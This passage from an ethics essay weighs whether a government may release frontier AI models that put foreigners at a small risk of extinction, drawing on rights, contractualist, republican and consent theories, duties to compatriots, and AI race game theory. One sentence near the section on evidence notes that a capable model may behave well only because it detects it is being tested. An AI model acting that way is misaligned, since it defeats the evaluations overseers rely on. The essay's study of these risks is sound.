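Another objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses can let far-fetched possibilities decide almost everything, much as Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on this planet. If their lives count too, the expected loss from the release rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement, even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to cause a global catastrophe, so anyone who took such calculations literally would have to stay at home. He gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but won't call the release forbidden on that calculation alone.

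*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to ignore very small probabilities consistently. In the paper's story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and then repeats the offer. Each swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night. Anyone who evaluates such gambles must therefore accept one of three uncomfortable positions. They can be reckless and give up a sure good for a minute chance of a huge one, be timid and refuse an enormous gain because of a slight extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises with losses.

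Whether a risk falls below a cutoff also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. If a government ignores any outcome with a chance below one in 100 million, it could divide the one-in-a-million catastrophe into a thousand slightly different catastrophes, each with a chance of one in a billion, and ignore them all.

The objection is weaker against the release than it first appears. One in a million is far larger than 10<sup>-21</sup>, and regulators already act on probabilities smaller than one in a million. Aviation authorities, for example, want failures that would bring down an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. The loss is also limited to eight billion lives if future people are not counted. The same objection applies when companies weigh the risk against an unlikely but almost limitless benefit.

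### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

Some people would accept a risk far greater than one in a million. In a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and why anything exists. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

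Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest extinction risk at which one would still let AI development continue. He reports Aaronson's argument that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no exact number for himself, but says it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%. A 2% chance of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths. It is also unclear why a farmer in Senegal should have to live with the level of danger that someone else accepts out of curiosity.

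Limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches about 51% after 35 releases. Häggström therefore warns that a few dozen releases at Aaronson's 2% would make extinction more likely than survival. He counts the models of all companies together, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. People in Senegal face both American and Chinese releases, so a government that assesses each release separately can't know how much total risk it is adding to. To keep the total for 35 releases below 2%, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

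The 51% figure assumes that the risks of each release are independent. If all the models shared one possible flaw that would already show in the first release, surviving that release would be good evidence that the others were safe, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. On the other hand, the risk per release probably rises as models become more capable.

### Rights against being put at risk

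If people have a right not to be killed, they presumably have some right not to be exposed to a risk of death. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a risk can be and still violate such a right. According to the Stanford entry, if every increase in risk violates a right, nobody may drive a car in a town where other people live. Counting only risks above a certain threshold as violations would avoid this problem, but the threshold would need a justification, which is hard to find in a tradition that considers even the theft of a penny a violation.

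Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to avoid using a threshold. People may impose risks that they can control, such as those of careful driving, because a ban would restrict everyone's freedom too much. Uncontrolled risks of serious harm need a special justification. An emergency can sometimes provide one, for example when exposing some people to a small danger gives a very good chance of saving others. A permanent practice must meet a stricter test. It must be necessary to prevent greater risks, and it must leave each person exposed to it with better protection of their rights than they would otherwise have. Society must also insure the victims, and those who gain most from the practice should contribute most.

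A model that mainly makes Americans richer fails this test, because Steigleder rules out endangering some people only to reduce the risks or increase the opportunities of others. A model that protected Kenyans from pandemics might pass, if it lowered each Kenyan's risk of death by more than one in a million and no safer option would do the same. Even then, insurance is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Steigleder calls for special precaution against catastrophic risks and prefers measures that are too strong to ones that are too weak, unless the measures themselves could cause a catastrophe.

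Steigleder admits that his test is open to abuse, because a government can nearly always claim that a risky practice prevents something worse, such as a rival's victory. A deeper difficulty is that a risk seems to harm nobody if it never materialises. Steigleder recounts an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about a toxin that makes ill only the quarter of exposed workers who are vulnerable to it. Each worker is either vulnerable or not, so the 25% figure reflects only what observers don't know and has no effect on what happens to anyone.

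According to *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021), one popular reply is that risk is itself a harm. In the philosopher John Oberdiek's version, as *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* explains it, risk harms people by taking away safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps in it. Walkers can choose another path, but nobody can avoid a worldwide catastrophe. This reply is much stronger when the risk is 2% than when it is one in a million, because a one-in-a-million chance hardly makes any option unsafe in the ordinary sense.

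### Contractualism before and after the outcome

Contractualists ask whether one can justify an action to each person it affects. On T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one by one and do not add them up, so a small benefit to millions can't outweigh one person's death. Which risks they would allow depends on whether they assess complaints before or after the outcome is known.

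Johann Frick defends the view from beforehand in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, a complaint weakens as the harm becomes less likely. The release exposes a woman in Senegal to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death, which American agencies would value at a little over $10. If the model also gives her better medical advice, she gains overall and has no reasonable objection. Even if she gets nothing, her complaint is weak, and an American who would miss out on a much better job without the model has a stronger one, so the release is probably acceptable. But the view does not add different people's complaints together. It therefore treats a small risk to her alone the same as that risk to all eight billion people, which makes it a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

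Scanlon's book assesses complaints after the fact. If the catastrophe happens, the woman in Senegal has lost her life so that others could have a better product, and she could reasonably reject any principle that allowed this. The release is then wrong, however small the chance was. By the same reasoning, aviation is wrong, since plane crashes occasionally kill people on the ground who never fly. To avoid this, a contractualist could discount the complaint by the chance that anyone will be killed. But then a chemical that is certain to kill 8,000 unknown people around the world comes out far worse than the AI model, even though each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same. This is because the chemical is sure to have victims and the AI model almost certainly won't have any. The result is strange, and most people who worry about extinction would rank the two the other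 way round.

Other contract theories are based on what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility, which again means judging risks by expected harm. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to outcomes, his rule forbids the release, but it also forbids anything else that could end in extinction. Hansson doubts that the thought experiment helps with real risks, since people deciding about those know who they are.

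### Domination and aggression

Republican philosophers think people are unfree when someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is the main modern statement of this view, and Maheshwari and Nyholm's *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) applies it to risk. The paper begins with Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them because they feared for safety on their streets. As van de Poel summarises the paper's standard, a risk is acceptable as long as it does not let those who impose it exercise arbitrary power over other people's safe options.

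Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. People who are exposed but have no say depend on those who decide, and are in danger of being dominated by them. The residents of Chandler could at least vote for the officials who regulate the roads, but Kenyans are exposed to American AI and cannot vote in American elections. The release is therefore wrong at a risk of one in a million, and would still be wrong at one in a billion. Making the model safer would not solve the problem, but giving third countries real power to contest the decision might.

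Critics reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is possible, an objection that *Freedom and Domination* (2024) discusses. If they are right, a one-in-a-billion risk takes away hardly any freedom. The republican standard also sets no upper limit on risk. If an international body in which Kenya had a fair vote approved a 2% risk of extinction, the standard would not count that as domination.

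An online essay from 2023, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, goes further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The argument has three steps:

1. Building AGI carries a real risk of extinction, and someone who stakes other people's lives on a bet wrongs them even if they would share in the winnings.
2. Even an AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted could impose their values on everyone else.
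3. Many people and states will therefore regard deployment as hostile, and some, possibly with nuclear weapons, may use force to stop it.

In the essay's analogy, someone drugs a short-sighted man in an alley and performs successful eye surgery on him. The man sees better afterwards but has good reason to be angry, because he had no choice.

One commenter objected that the argument also condemns industrialisation, which changed everyone's life without their consent and did a great deal of good. He also expected companies to sell AGI that does whatever the customer wants, in which case no single set of values would win. That prediction is a good answer to the second step of the argument, if the technology does spread that widely. The first step still stands, because industrialisation did not threaten to kill everyone at once.

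A release is still not "aggression" in law, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition requires armed force. It would therefore not entitle another state to bomb a data centre in self-defence. The moral case for calling it aggression is also weak, because carelessness with strangers' lives is a different wrong from attacking them. The third step may well be right as a prediction, though, because a nuclear-armed government that expects to lose everything is unlikely to wait for legal justification.

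### Consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the driver and the three passengers. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering. Consent would answer several of the objections above, since people who freely accept a risk have little to complain about.

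The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that in medicine, informed consent gives one patient a veto even against many expert physicians. This works because the treatment mainly concerns that patient. If everyone affected by a power station or a new road had a veto, hardly anyone could build anything. If the risk were worldwide, any one of eight billion people could block it. Hansson nevertheless denies that anything less than an individual veto counts as informed consent, because, as Häggström quotes him, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A majority vote may be a fair way to decide, but it does not mean that the minority has consented.

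Häggström agrees that the medical concept of consent does not fit large engineering projects, and asks instead for democratic consent from the whole population. That would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He thinks the companies need such consent even if nothing goes wrong, because their success would upend the labour market and much else.

An American election, however well informed, would leave out about 96% of the people at risk, so their governments would have to consent for them. Requiring all 193 UN members to agree would give each a veto, while requiring only a majority would still expose the outvoted countries. Some governments do not let their own people vote, so it is doubtful that they can accept a risk of death on their behalf. Others depend so heavily on American technology or aid that they could hardly refuse. Countries could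 more realistically agree on general rules, such as how much total risk to allow and who checks it, than on every release. Negotiating rules would also let them shape the proposal, whereas a vote on a finished model would only let them accept or reject it.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes an alternative that does not rely on consent. It holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other, but they all get to drive. Kenya has no frontier AI companies that expose Americans to similar risks, so Kenyans would have to receive other benefits in exchange. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends largely on what counts as equitable, and a government is likely to consider its own terms generous.

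### When most of the benefits stay at home

The standards differ most when the leading state keeps the benefits and the whole world bears the risk. Suppose the model leads to a medicine that saves 10,000 lives, 9,000 of them in the United States and 1,000 abroad. The United States has about 340 million of the world's eight billion people.

| | United States | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
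| Lives saved | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths from the release | 340 | 7,660 | 8,000 |
| Balance | +8,660 | −6,660 | +2,000 |

If only expected harm matters, the government may go ahead with the release, because it is expected to save a net 2,000 lives worldwide. That count gives foreigners the same weight as Americans, and the case for release would be stronger if foreigners counted for less. Steigleder's and Hansson's standards both forbid the release because it leaves people abroad worse off. Republican political theorists also object, because those people had no say in the decision.

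Contractualism gives more surprising verdicts. Judged in advance, the release gives the average American about 26 chances in a million of being saved and one in a million of being killed. The average foreigner faces the same risk for about 0.13 chances in a million of being saved. An American therefore has a much stronger complaint against a ban than a foreigner has against the release, and the release is acceptable unless being endangered counts as much worse than missing a benefit. If complaints are instead judged by what actually happens, the victims of a catastrophe would have the gravest possible complaint, but so would patients who died because a ban kept the medicine from them. This version of contractualism forbids risking lives for a better product, but it gives no clear answer when people could die either way.

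The result changes if the United States shares the medicine. If the medicine saves more than 7,660 people abroad, spread fairly across countries, the release may satisfy Hansson. It may also satisfy Steigleder if there is no safer way to get the medicine and someone insures against the lesser accidents. Republican theorists would still object, because the United States could stop sharing whenever it liked.

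A government unsure which standard is correct could score each option under every moral theory, weight the scores by its confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest total. Van de Poel tries this on a pandemic lockdown with invented numbers, and a full lockdown wins with 31 points against 26 for each alternative. He rejects the method because the theories share no common scale and because a total doesn't give the public a reason for the decision. He proposes that decision-makers instead weigh the moral reasons together until their principles and judgements are consistent. That seems right for risks abroad, because it would give Kenya reasons it could dispute.

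### What a government would have to show

Each standard requires different evidence, and much of it has nothing to do with the model itself.

| Standard | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Expected harm | Estimates of the risk and the benefits, also for safer options such as a later release |
| Rights | That each exposed population is safer with the model, that nothing less risky would do, and that insurance exists |
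| Contractualism, beforehand | The risk and benefit for the worst-placed individuals abroad, not only averages |
| Contractualism, afterwards | A reason that a victim could not reasonably reject, including what others would have lost without the release |
| Non-domination | That foreign governments saw the evidence in time and had the power to contest the decision |
| Equitable system | What each exposed country gets in return for the risk |
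| Collective consent | Informed agreement by legitimate representatives who were free to refuse |

Only non-domination and consent could, in principle, be applied without a reliable estimate of the risk, and even then people would want one before they agreed. Such an estimate is very hard to get. Engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure to show, from trials alone and with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and that a capable model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Testing also exposes the testers to the model before anyone knows it is safe.

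Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on the developers, who would have to show before deployment that the risk is small. His own estimate of more than 10% is contestable, but nobody has shown that the risk is as low as one in a million. The size of the risk matters more than the choice of standard. At 2%, each person on Earth faces 20,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the example, and without consent, no ordinary commercial benefit would justify that under any of these standards. A government that relies on a lenient standard must first show that the risk is low enough to meet it.

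## What a leading state owes foreigners compared with its own citizens

Every government spends more on its own citizens than on anyone else, and hardly anybody objects. Americans pay for schools in Ohio but not in Kenya. If governments may also favor their own citizens on safety, the US government could give less weight to the dangers that its AI companies create for people abroad, who make up about 96% of the world's population. Philosophers give very different reasons why a government may put its citizens first, and how far it may do so depends on the reason.

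### Why citizens might come first

Statists think the full demands of social justice apply only among people who share a state. Nagel (2015) gives the best-known argument in *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish version of a 2005 article. A state forces its citizens to obey its laws but also makes those laws in their name, so each citizen is both subject to the laws and, in a sense, their co-author. Citizens can therefore ask why the system leaves some of them worse off through bad luck. American immigration law may ruin the plans of a woman in Senegal, but nobody asks her to accept it as her own law. On this view, the US government has to respect her basic human rights but need not give her interests equal weight.

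Nagel admits that this view is convenient for people in rich countries, though he thinks it is probably right. It is less convenient for a country that endangers others, because he holds that states have a right to be left alone only if they don't harm outsiders. He also holds that everyone has rights against violence, whatever state they live in. These rights forbid killing an innocent person even to save your own life. He also accepts a duty to rescue people from extreme danger when you can do so without seriously sacrificing your own aims.

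Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, records an objection to basing people's claim to equality on their co-authorship of the laws. The subjects of an authoritarian state would then seem to have a weaker claim than the citizens of a democracy, which is surely backwards. Nagel's remarks on colonial rule suggest the reply that even an unelected government claims to serve its subjects and expects their support, so it rules in their name in a loose sense. The dispute affects what China owes its own citizens but not what it owes foreigners, whose protection comes from human rights.

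*Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller 2005) bases special duties to compatriots on nationhood instead of coercion. It argues that a nation can be a valuable community partly because its members have special duties to each other. These duties compete with duties to outsiders, and which takes priority depends on the duty at stake. A government may favour its own people when it distributes resources or protects people's rights against third parties. Its duty to step in when another government has failed is weaker still. But it must not violate foreigners' rights itself, even to benefit its own people. Miller offers no simple rule for which takes priority when domestic justice conflicts with fairness abroad over the environment.

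Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that a government may treat its own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. It may conscript its citizens, requisition their ships, dam their river and let a factory's fumes drift over their farms, but it may do none of this to people across the border. His example closest to AI is the Price-Anderson Act, which at the time limited the liability of American nuclear operators to $560 million. If a reactor near Detroit had melted down as Chernobyl did and polluted Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit for damage to Canadians. By the same reasoning, Congress could cap what AI companies owe Americans, but that cap would not determine what the United States owes Canada.

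Goodin thinks duties to compatriots are general duties that the world has divided among governments. Everyone has a duty to save a drowning swimmer, but a hundred rescuers would get in each other's way, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. Governments have the same role for their own populations. When people have no government to protect them, or one that is unable to, all the other governments share the duty. Goodin rejects the alternative explanation that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, because such a club would admit every hard-working foreign resident and expel citizens too disabled ever to contribute.

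Goodin was thinking mainly of refugees, who have no government protecting them. Kenyans have a government, but it has no authority to inspect a laboratory in California, so they are close to having no protector against this danger.

Cosmopolitans hold that borders have no basic moral importance, because being born in a poor country is as much a matter of luck as being born to poor parents. Peter Singer argues that we must prevent something bad, however far away it is, whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Thomas Pogge is more cautious. He doesn't dispute the common belief that duties not to harm come before duties to help, and that we should help family before strangers, but he argues that rich countries harm the poor by upholding economic rules that foreseeably keep them poor. If he is right, even people who deny any duty to help abroad may owe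 a great deal of compensation, as *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* discusses.

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti tries to keep sovereign states and make them answerable to outsiders. In Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2017), which first appeared in 2013, he compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. Countries no longer live that far apart. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, concludes that governments are trustees of humanity as well as of their own people, and gives three reasons:

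- A people cannot run its own life if foreign governments make decisions that shape it and never hear its views.
- All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently.
- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state must explain why it keeps part of it to itself.

The duties Benvenisti derives are deliberately modest. A government must consider foreigners' interests, give those affected a voice, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may have to accept losses too. These duties hold even if other states don't reciprocate, although a government may take that into account. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 climate opinion, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads this as support for his theory. However, the court was writing about duties to future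 generations, so the phrase only indirectly supports duties to today's foreigners.

These writers would disagree bitterly about foreign aid, but they are much closer on harm. None of them thinks a government may injure people because they are not its citizens. The main dissenter is Thomas Hobbes, who compared sovereigns to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other and thought nothing between them was just or unjust. A government that followed Hobbes would protect Kenyans only when this was prudent. Nagel agrees with Hobbes that justice needs a state, but he does not think prudence is the only reason to protect foreigners.

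### Whether racing harms people or only fails to help them

The US government would be failing to help foreigners if it kept an AI-designed cancer drug for Americans, and it would be harming them if its army's model shut down a hospital in Nairobi. Racing, which means developing AI faster and somewhat less safely in order to get there first, falls somewhere between the two.

A government that fails to stop companies on its territory from endangering foreigners is closer to harming those foreigners than to withholding aid, because it claims the sole right to police that territory. Kenya may not send inspectors to California or switch off a data centre in Texas, however worried it is. By keeping other governments out, the United States has taken on the job of controlling what happens inside. A defender of racing could say that the companies create the danger and the government merely fails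 to stop them, which would put the matter among Miller's duties to protect people from third parties, where a government may favour its own citizens. That defence would be reasonable if the third party were a gang in another country, where the United States does not claim the sole right to police.

The defence is even weaker when the government itself adds to the danger. In 2023 Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that states that see AI development as a race might sidestep ethical principles altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough. An official who waives a safety test to gain two months increases the danger, and so does a legislature that blocks other authorities from requiring the test. Subsidies are less clear-cut. Paying for chips speeds up both careful and careless work, so a subsidy contributes to harm mainly when the government knows that the recipient is neglecting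 safety.

Another defence is that AI leaves third countries better off overall. The philosopher Mathias Risse made a similar reply to Pogge, arguing that the global economic order does not harm the poor and plausibly deserves credit for much of the improvement in human well-being over the last 200 years. Both can appeal to real facts, because Risse compares the present with the past, while Pogge compares it with fairer rules that the world could have adopted.

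Racing should be compared with developing the same technology more carefully. Kenya may gain a great deal from AI medicine, but it gains nothing from a skipped test unless the medicine arrives sooner as a result. If it does, the lives saved by the earlier arrival should be counted. A leading state whose technology benefits foreigners must still limit the risks it imposes on them, just as a factory that employs people on both sides of a border must still filter its smoke.

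Racing counts as harming foreigners to the extent that the government itself adds avoidable risk. When the government leaves AI companies alone, racing counts as a serious failure to control them. Only refusing to share the benefits is plainly a failure to help. The argument that China would create the same danger anyway bears on the separate question of whether the harm can be excused.

### What leadership adds

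A leading state might owe more than other states because it causes the risk, profits from it, or can reduce it. Each of these grounds corresponds to a principle in debates about who should pay for climate change, but the principles work somewhat differently for AI.

The polluter-pays principle charges whoever caused the problem. It is difficult to apply to climate change because many of the emitters are dead and did not know what burning coal would do. By contrast, the developers of frontier AI are alive, and several of them have warned of the dangers themselves. Dividing the bill is harder, because AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same damage whoever emits it. Computing capacity is a poor substitute, since one careless laboratory with few chips may create more danger than a careful one with many.

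Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who profit contribute even if they did nothing wrong. American companies and their shareholders would pay a large share, and so would the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose firms supply the chipmaking machines and chips. Even a Kenyan nurse who uses a chatbot benefits a little. The principle is useful for raising a compensation fund but a poor guide to who must prevent accidents, because people can profit from a danger they have no control over.

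If duties are assigned by ability to pay, they fall on rich countries in general. Norway could easily afford to help, but its money would not give it the right to inspect American AI laboratories. For AI, the ability that matters is mostly legal authority over the companies, and the government with that authority also governs the territory where the risk originates. Responsibility is usually harder to assign in climate policy, because the countries that emitted most in the past, those that emit most now and those best able to pay are often different.

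In *Special Responsibilities*, Bukovansky, Clark, Eckersley and colleagues (2012) would assign special responsibilities to those who can do most for the people most vulnerable to a global risk, particularly when those people depend on them. They hold the United States responsible for acting on climate change because its emissions helped to create the problem, because it has the money and technology to act, and because acting would not impoverish Americans. All three reasons also apply to AI safety tests. The last might not apply to a permanent halt to frontier AI, which might cost Americans a great deal.

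A state owes foreigners more when it causes them risk than when it is merely able to help them. Causing risk falls under the strict duty not to harm, whereas most of these writers allow a state some partiality toward its own citizens in its duty to help. Even if the United States could show that its companies added no danger, it would still owe third countries something because it can help them, but much less.

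Having taken risks in the past does not entitle a state to take more. In climate negotiations, some have proposed "grandfathering", which gives the largest emitters the largest future allowances. Hayward, in *Climate Change and Ethics*, treats this as at best a pragmatic concession to get polluters to sign, and reports the objection that it would lock poorer countries into underdevelopment. A treaty that allotted risky AI work by present shares would have the same flaw, because it would reward the two countries that raced and leave all others having to ask them for access.

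### When responsibility becomes a claim to rule

Madeleine Albright, as US secretary of state, called her country the "indispensable nation" and said that it "sees further than others do". In a 2013 review of *Special Responsibilities*, the political scientist Stephen Walt observes that governments sometimes talk this way to win support at home for costly action abroad, and sometimes to escape rules that weaker states must follow. The United States could make a similar argument about AI, claiming that only it can be trusted to make AI safe, that it therefore owes it to humanity to win, and that safety rules that slow it down are irresponsible. That argument would use a duty to third countries to justify endangering them.

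China can make the same argument. *Unpacking the politics of great power responsibility*, a study of China's part in building the international order during the Second World War and the Cold War, links great powers' responsibilities to their status and entitlements. If responsibilities come with status, each rival has a motive to claim them, and each can describe the other's lead as a threat to the world. Trusteeship has a worse history, because colonial powers called themselves trustees of the peoples they conquered and used the idea to justify exploiting them.

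Benvenisti answers that his kind of trusteeship restricts the powerful. It gives foreigners a voice in the leading state's decisions without giving that state a right to intervene in theirs. This is a good answer in principle, but the leading state still decides how much weight to give to what foreigners say. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets different obligations for nuclear and non-nuclear states, illustrates the problem. The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals, but Walt points out that both kept spending money on modernising them, and he suspects that the cuts had more to do with saving money than with any special responsibility.

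A duty that comes from causing a risk is different from one that comes from being able to protect people. The first gives a state no right to lead, and it ends when the risk does. A company that must clean up a river does not gain the right to govern the villages downstream. The second is the one that governments can abuse, because a state can always say it needs more power to protect people better. A third country could reasonably ask what the leading state has given up so far to meet the responsibility it claims, for example by delaying releases or giving outside inspectors access. If it has given up nothing, the claim deserves little trust.

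### A safeguard that mostly protects foreigners

Suppose a way of testing AI agents creates an accident risk of 1,000 expected deaths. The risk is spread evenly over the world's population, so Americans bear about 4% of it, or 40 expected deaths, and everyone else bears the other 960. A safeguard that costs the United States $2 billion would remove the risk. At $10 million per prevented death, roughly the figure American agencies use, the safeguard is worth $0.4 billion to Americans and $9.6 billion to everyone else.

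A government that ignored foreigners would refuse, because it would be paying $2 billion for $0.4 billion of protection. If it gives each foreign life a fraction *w* of the weight of an American life, the most it should pay, in billions of dollars, is

0.4 + 9.6 × *w*

This limit reaches $2 billion when *w* is one-sixth, so a government could care five times as much about an American as about a Kenyan and still have to buy the safeguard. The limit is $1.36 billion at a weight of one-tenth and $5.2 billion at one-half. Even at one twenty-fourth, foreigners' safety would count for as much in total as Americans', because there are so many more foreigners.

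The formula fits duties to help. But a strict duty not to harm forbids the government to weigh its savings against other people's lives. If the risk is too large to impose without the safeguard, the government must either pay for the safeguard or stop the tests. Because it can always stop, it never has to pay more than the tests are worth to it.

| Position | If racing counts as harming | If it counts as failing to help |
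|---|---|---|
| Statism (Nagel) | Pay the full cost or stop the tests | Pay unless the sacrifice is serious, if the danger is extreme enough to call for rescue |
| National partiality (Miller) | Pay the full cost or stop the tests | Between $0.4 billion and $10 billion, depending on the weight of foreigners |
| Assigned duties (Goodin) | Pay the full cost or stop the tests | Up to $10 billion where people's own governments cannot protect them |
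| Cosmopolitanism (Singer) | Up to $10 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Cosmopolitanism (Pogge) | Pay the full cost or stop the tests, and compensate for any harm done | Less strict, with no fixed sum |
| Trusteeship (Benvenisti) | At least what the no-harm rule requires | $0.4 billion, or more to avert a catastrophe, after hearing those affected |

The dollar limits are interpretations, since none of these writers gives a figure. But $2 billion is about $6 per American, which would be hard to call a serious sacrifice. Benvenisti's minimum is the most lenient entry in the table. Up to $0.4 billion, the safeguard's domestic benefits cover its cost, so accommodating foreigners costs nothing. Beyond that, much depends on whether the 1,000 expected deaths come from many small accidents or from a tiny chance of an enormous one, which would more clearly be a catastrophe.

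Singer's position implies that someone who cared only about the number of lives saved would buy mosquito nets before funding the safeguard. Good charities can save a life for about $5,000, so $2 billion could save 400,000 people from malaria instead of 1,000 from AI. That reasoning is sound for a donor choosing between causes, but a government that endangers people in Kenya can't justify that by saving others in Malawi, unless one thinks only the total number of lives saved matters. In practice, money saved by skipping the safeguard would probably not go to malaria.

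The example also rests on an unstated choice about how to value lives in dollars. Economists often value safety by what people are willing to pay for it, and people in Kenya can pay far less than Americans. If the US government valued foreign deaths at local prices, the $9.6 billion would be much smaller, and the calculation would look impartial while giving most foreigners a low weight. Using one figure for everyone avoids this.

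Walt's main objection to special responsibilities is that few great powers behave as the theory says they should, because leaders are rewarded for serving their own citizens. He expects cooperation mostly when it suits the powerful. Cooperation to reduce the worst risks from AI should suit them. Even a US government that counted only American lives, at $10 million each, should pay up to $3.4 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, because 340 of the expected deaths are American. At a 2% chance, the expected American deaths rise to 6.8 million, worth $68 trillion, or more than two years of the country's economic output. A government that leaves such a risk in place is therefore failing its own citizens as well as foreigners. The weight it gives foreigners matters most for smaller accidents and for harms that fall mainly on countries with weaker defences.

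## How competition changes the risk to everyone

How much a race reduces safety depends on how many countries take part, how far apart they are and how much each fears another's victory. Researchers study this mainly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, because nobody can rerun the competition between the United States and China under different conditions. In most of their models, competition can make a state careless even when it would rather be careful. The models differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind and whether the prospect of a bigger disaster would slow anyone down.

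### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

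Each team gets

- 1 if its own AI succeeds;
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds;
- 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is how bad each team thinks another's victory would be. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know nothing about either side's capability and *μ* is 1, both choose the same safety level, *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. At enmity *e*, winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *s* × *e* × ε. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now riskier in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/(2*e*), where neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. At full enmity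 (*e* = 1), *s* is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. At an enmity of 0.5, *s* is 1 and neither team gives up any safety.

The formulas for other cases give the following chances of disaster, again with *μ* = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
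| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. More teams increase it here, because a team that wins only one time in five loses less by being careless. But more teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

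Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model of an AI race, the danger increases when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader considers only its lead over the second-place team. It can maintain a safety level equal to that lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so it takes almost no precautions when the lead is tiny.

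The model assumes that disaster is certain when the winner takes no precautions, so its percentages are not forecasts. If carelessness led to disaster only 15% of the time, the incentives would get worse. With two teams and no information, a team that cut safety by ε would lose 0.075ε and gain at least 0.85ε at full enmity, or 0.425ε at half enmity. Both teams would drop every precaution, and the risk would be the full 15%. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore get less care than one that is almost sure to cause disaster without precautions.

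### What each side knows about the other

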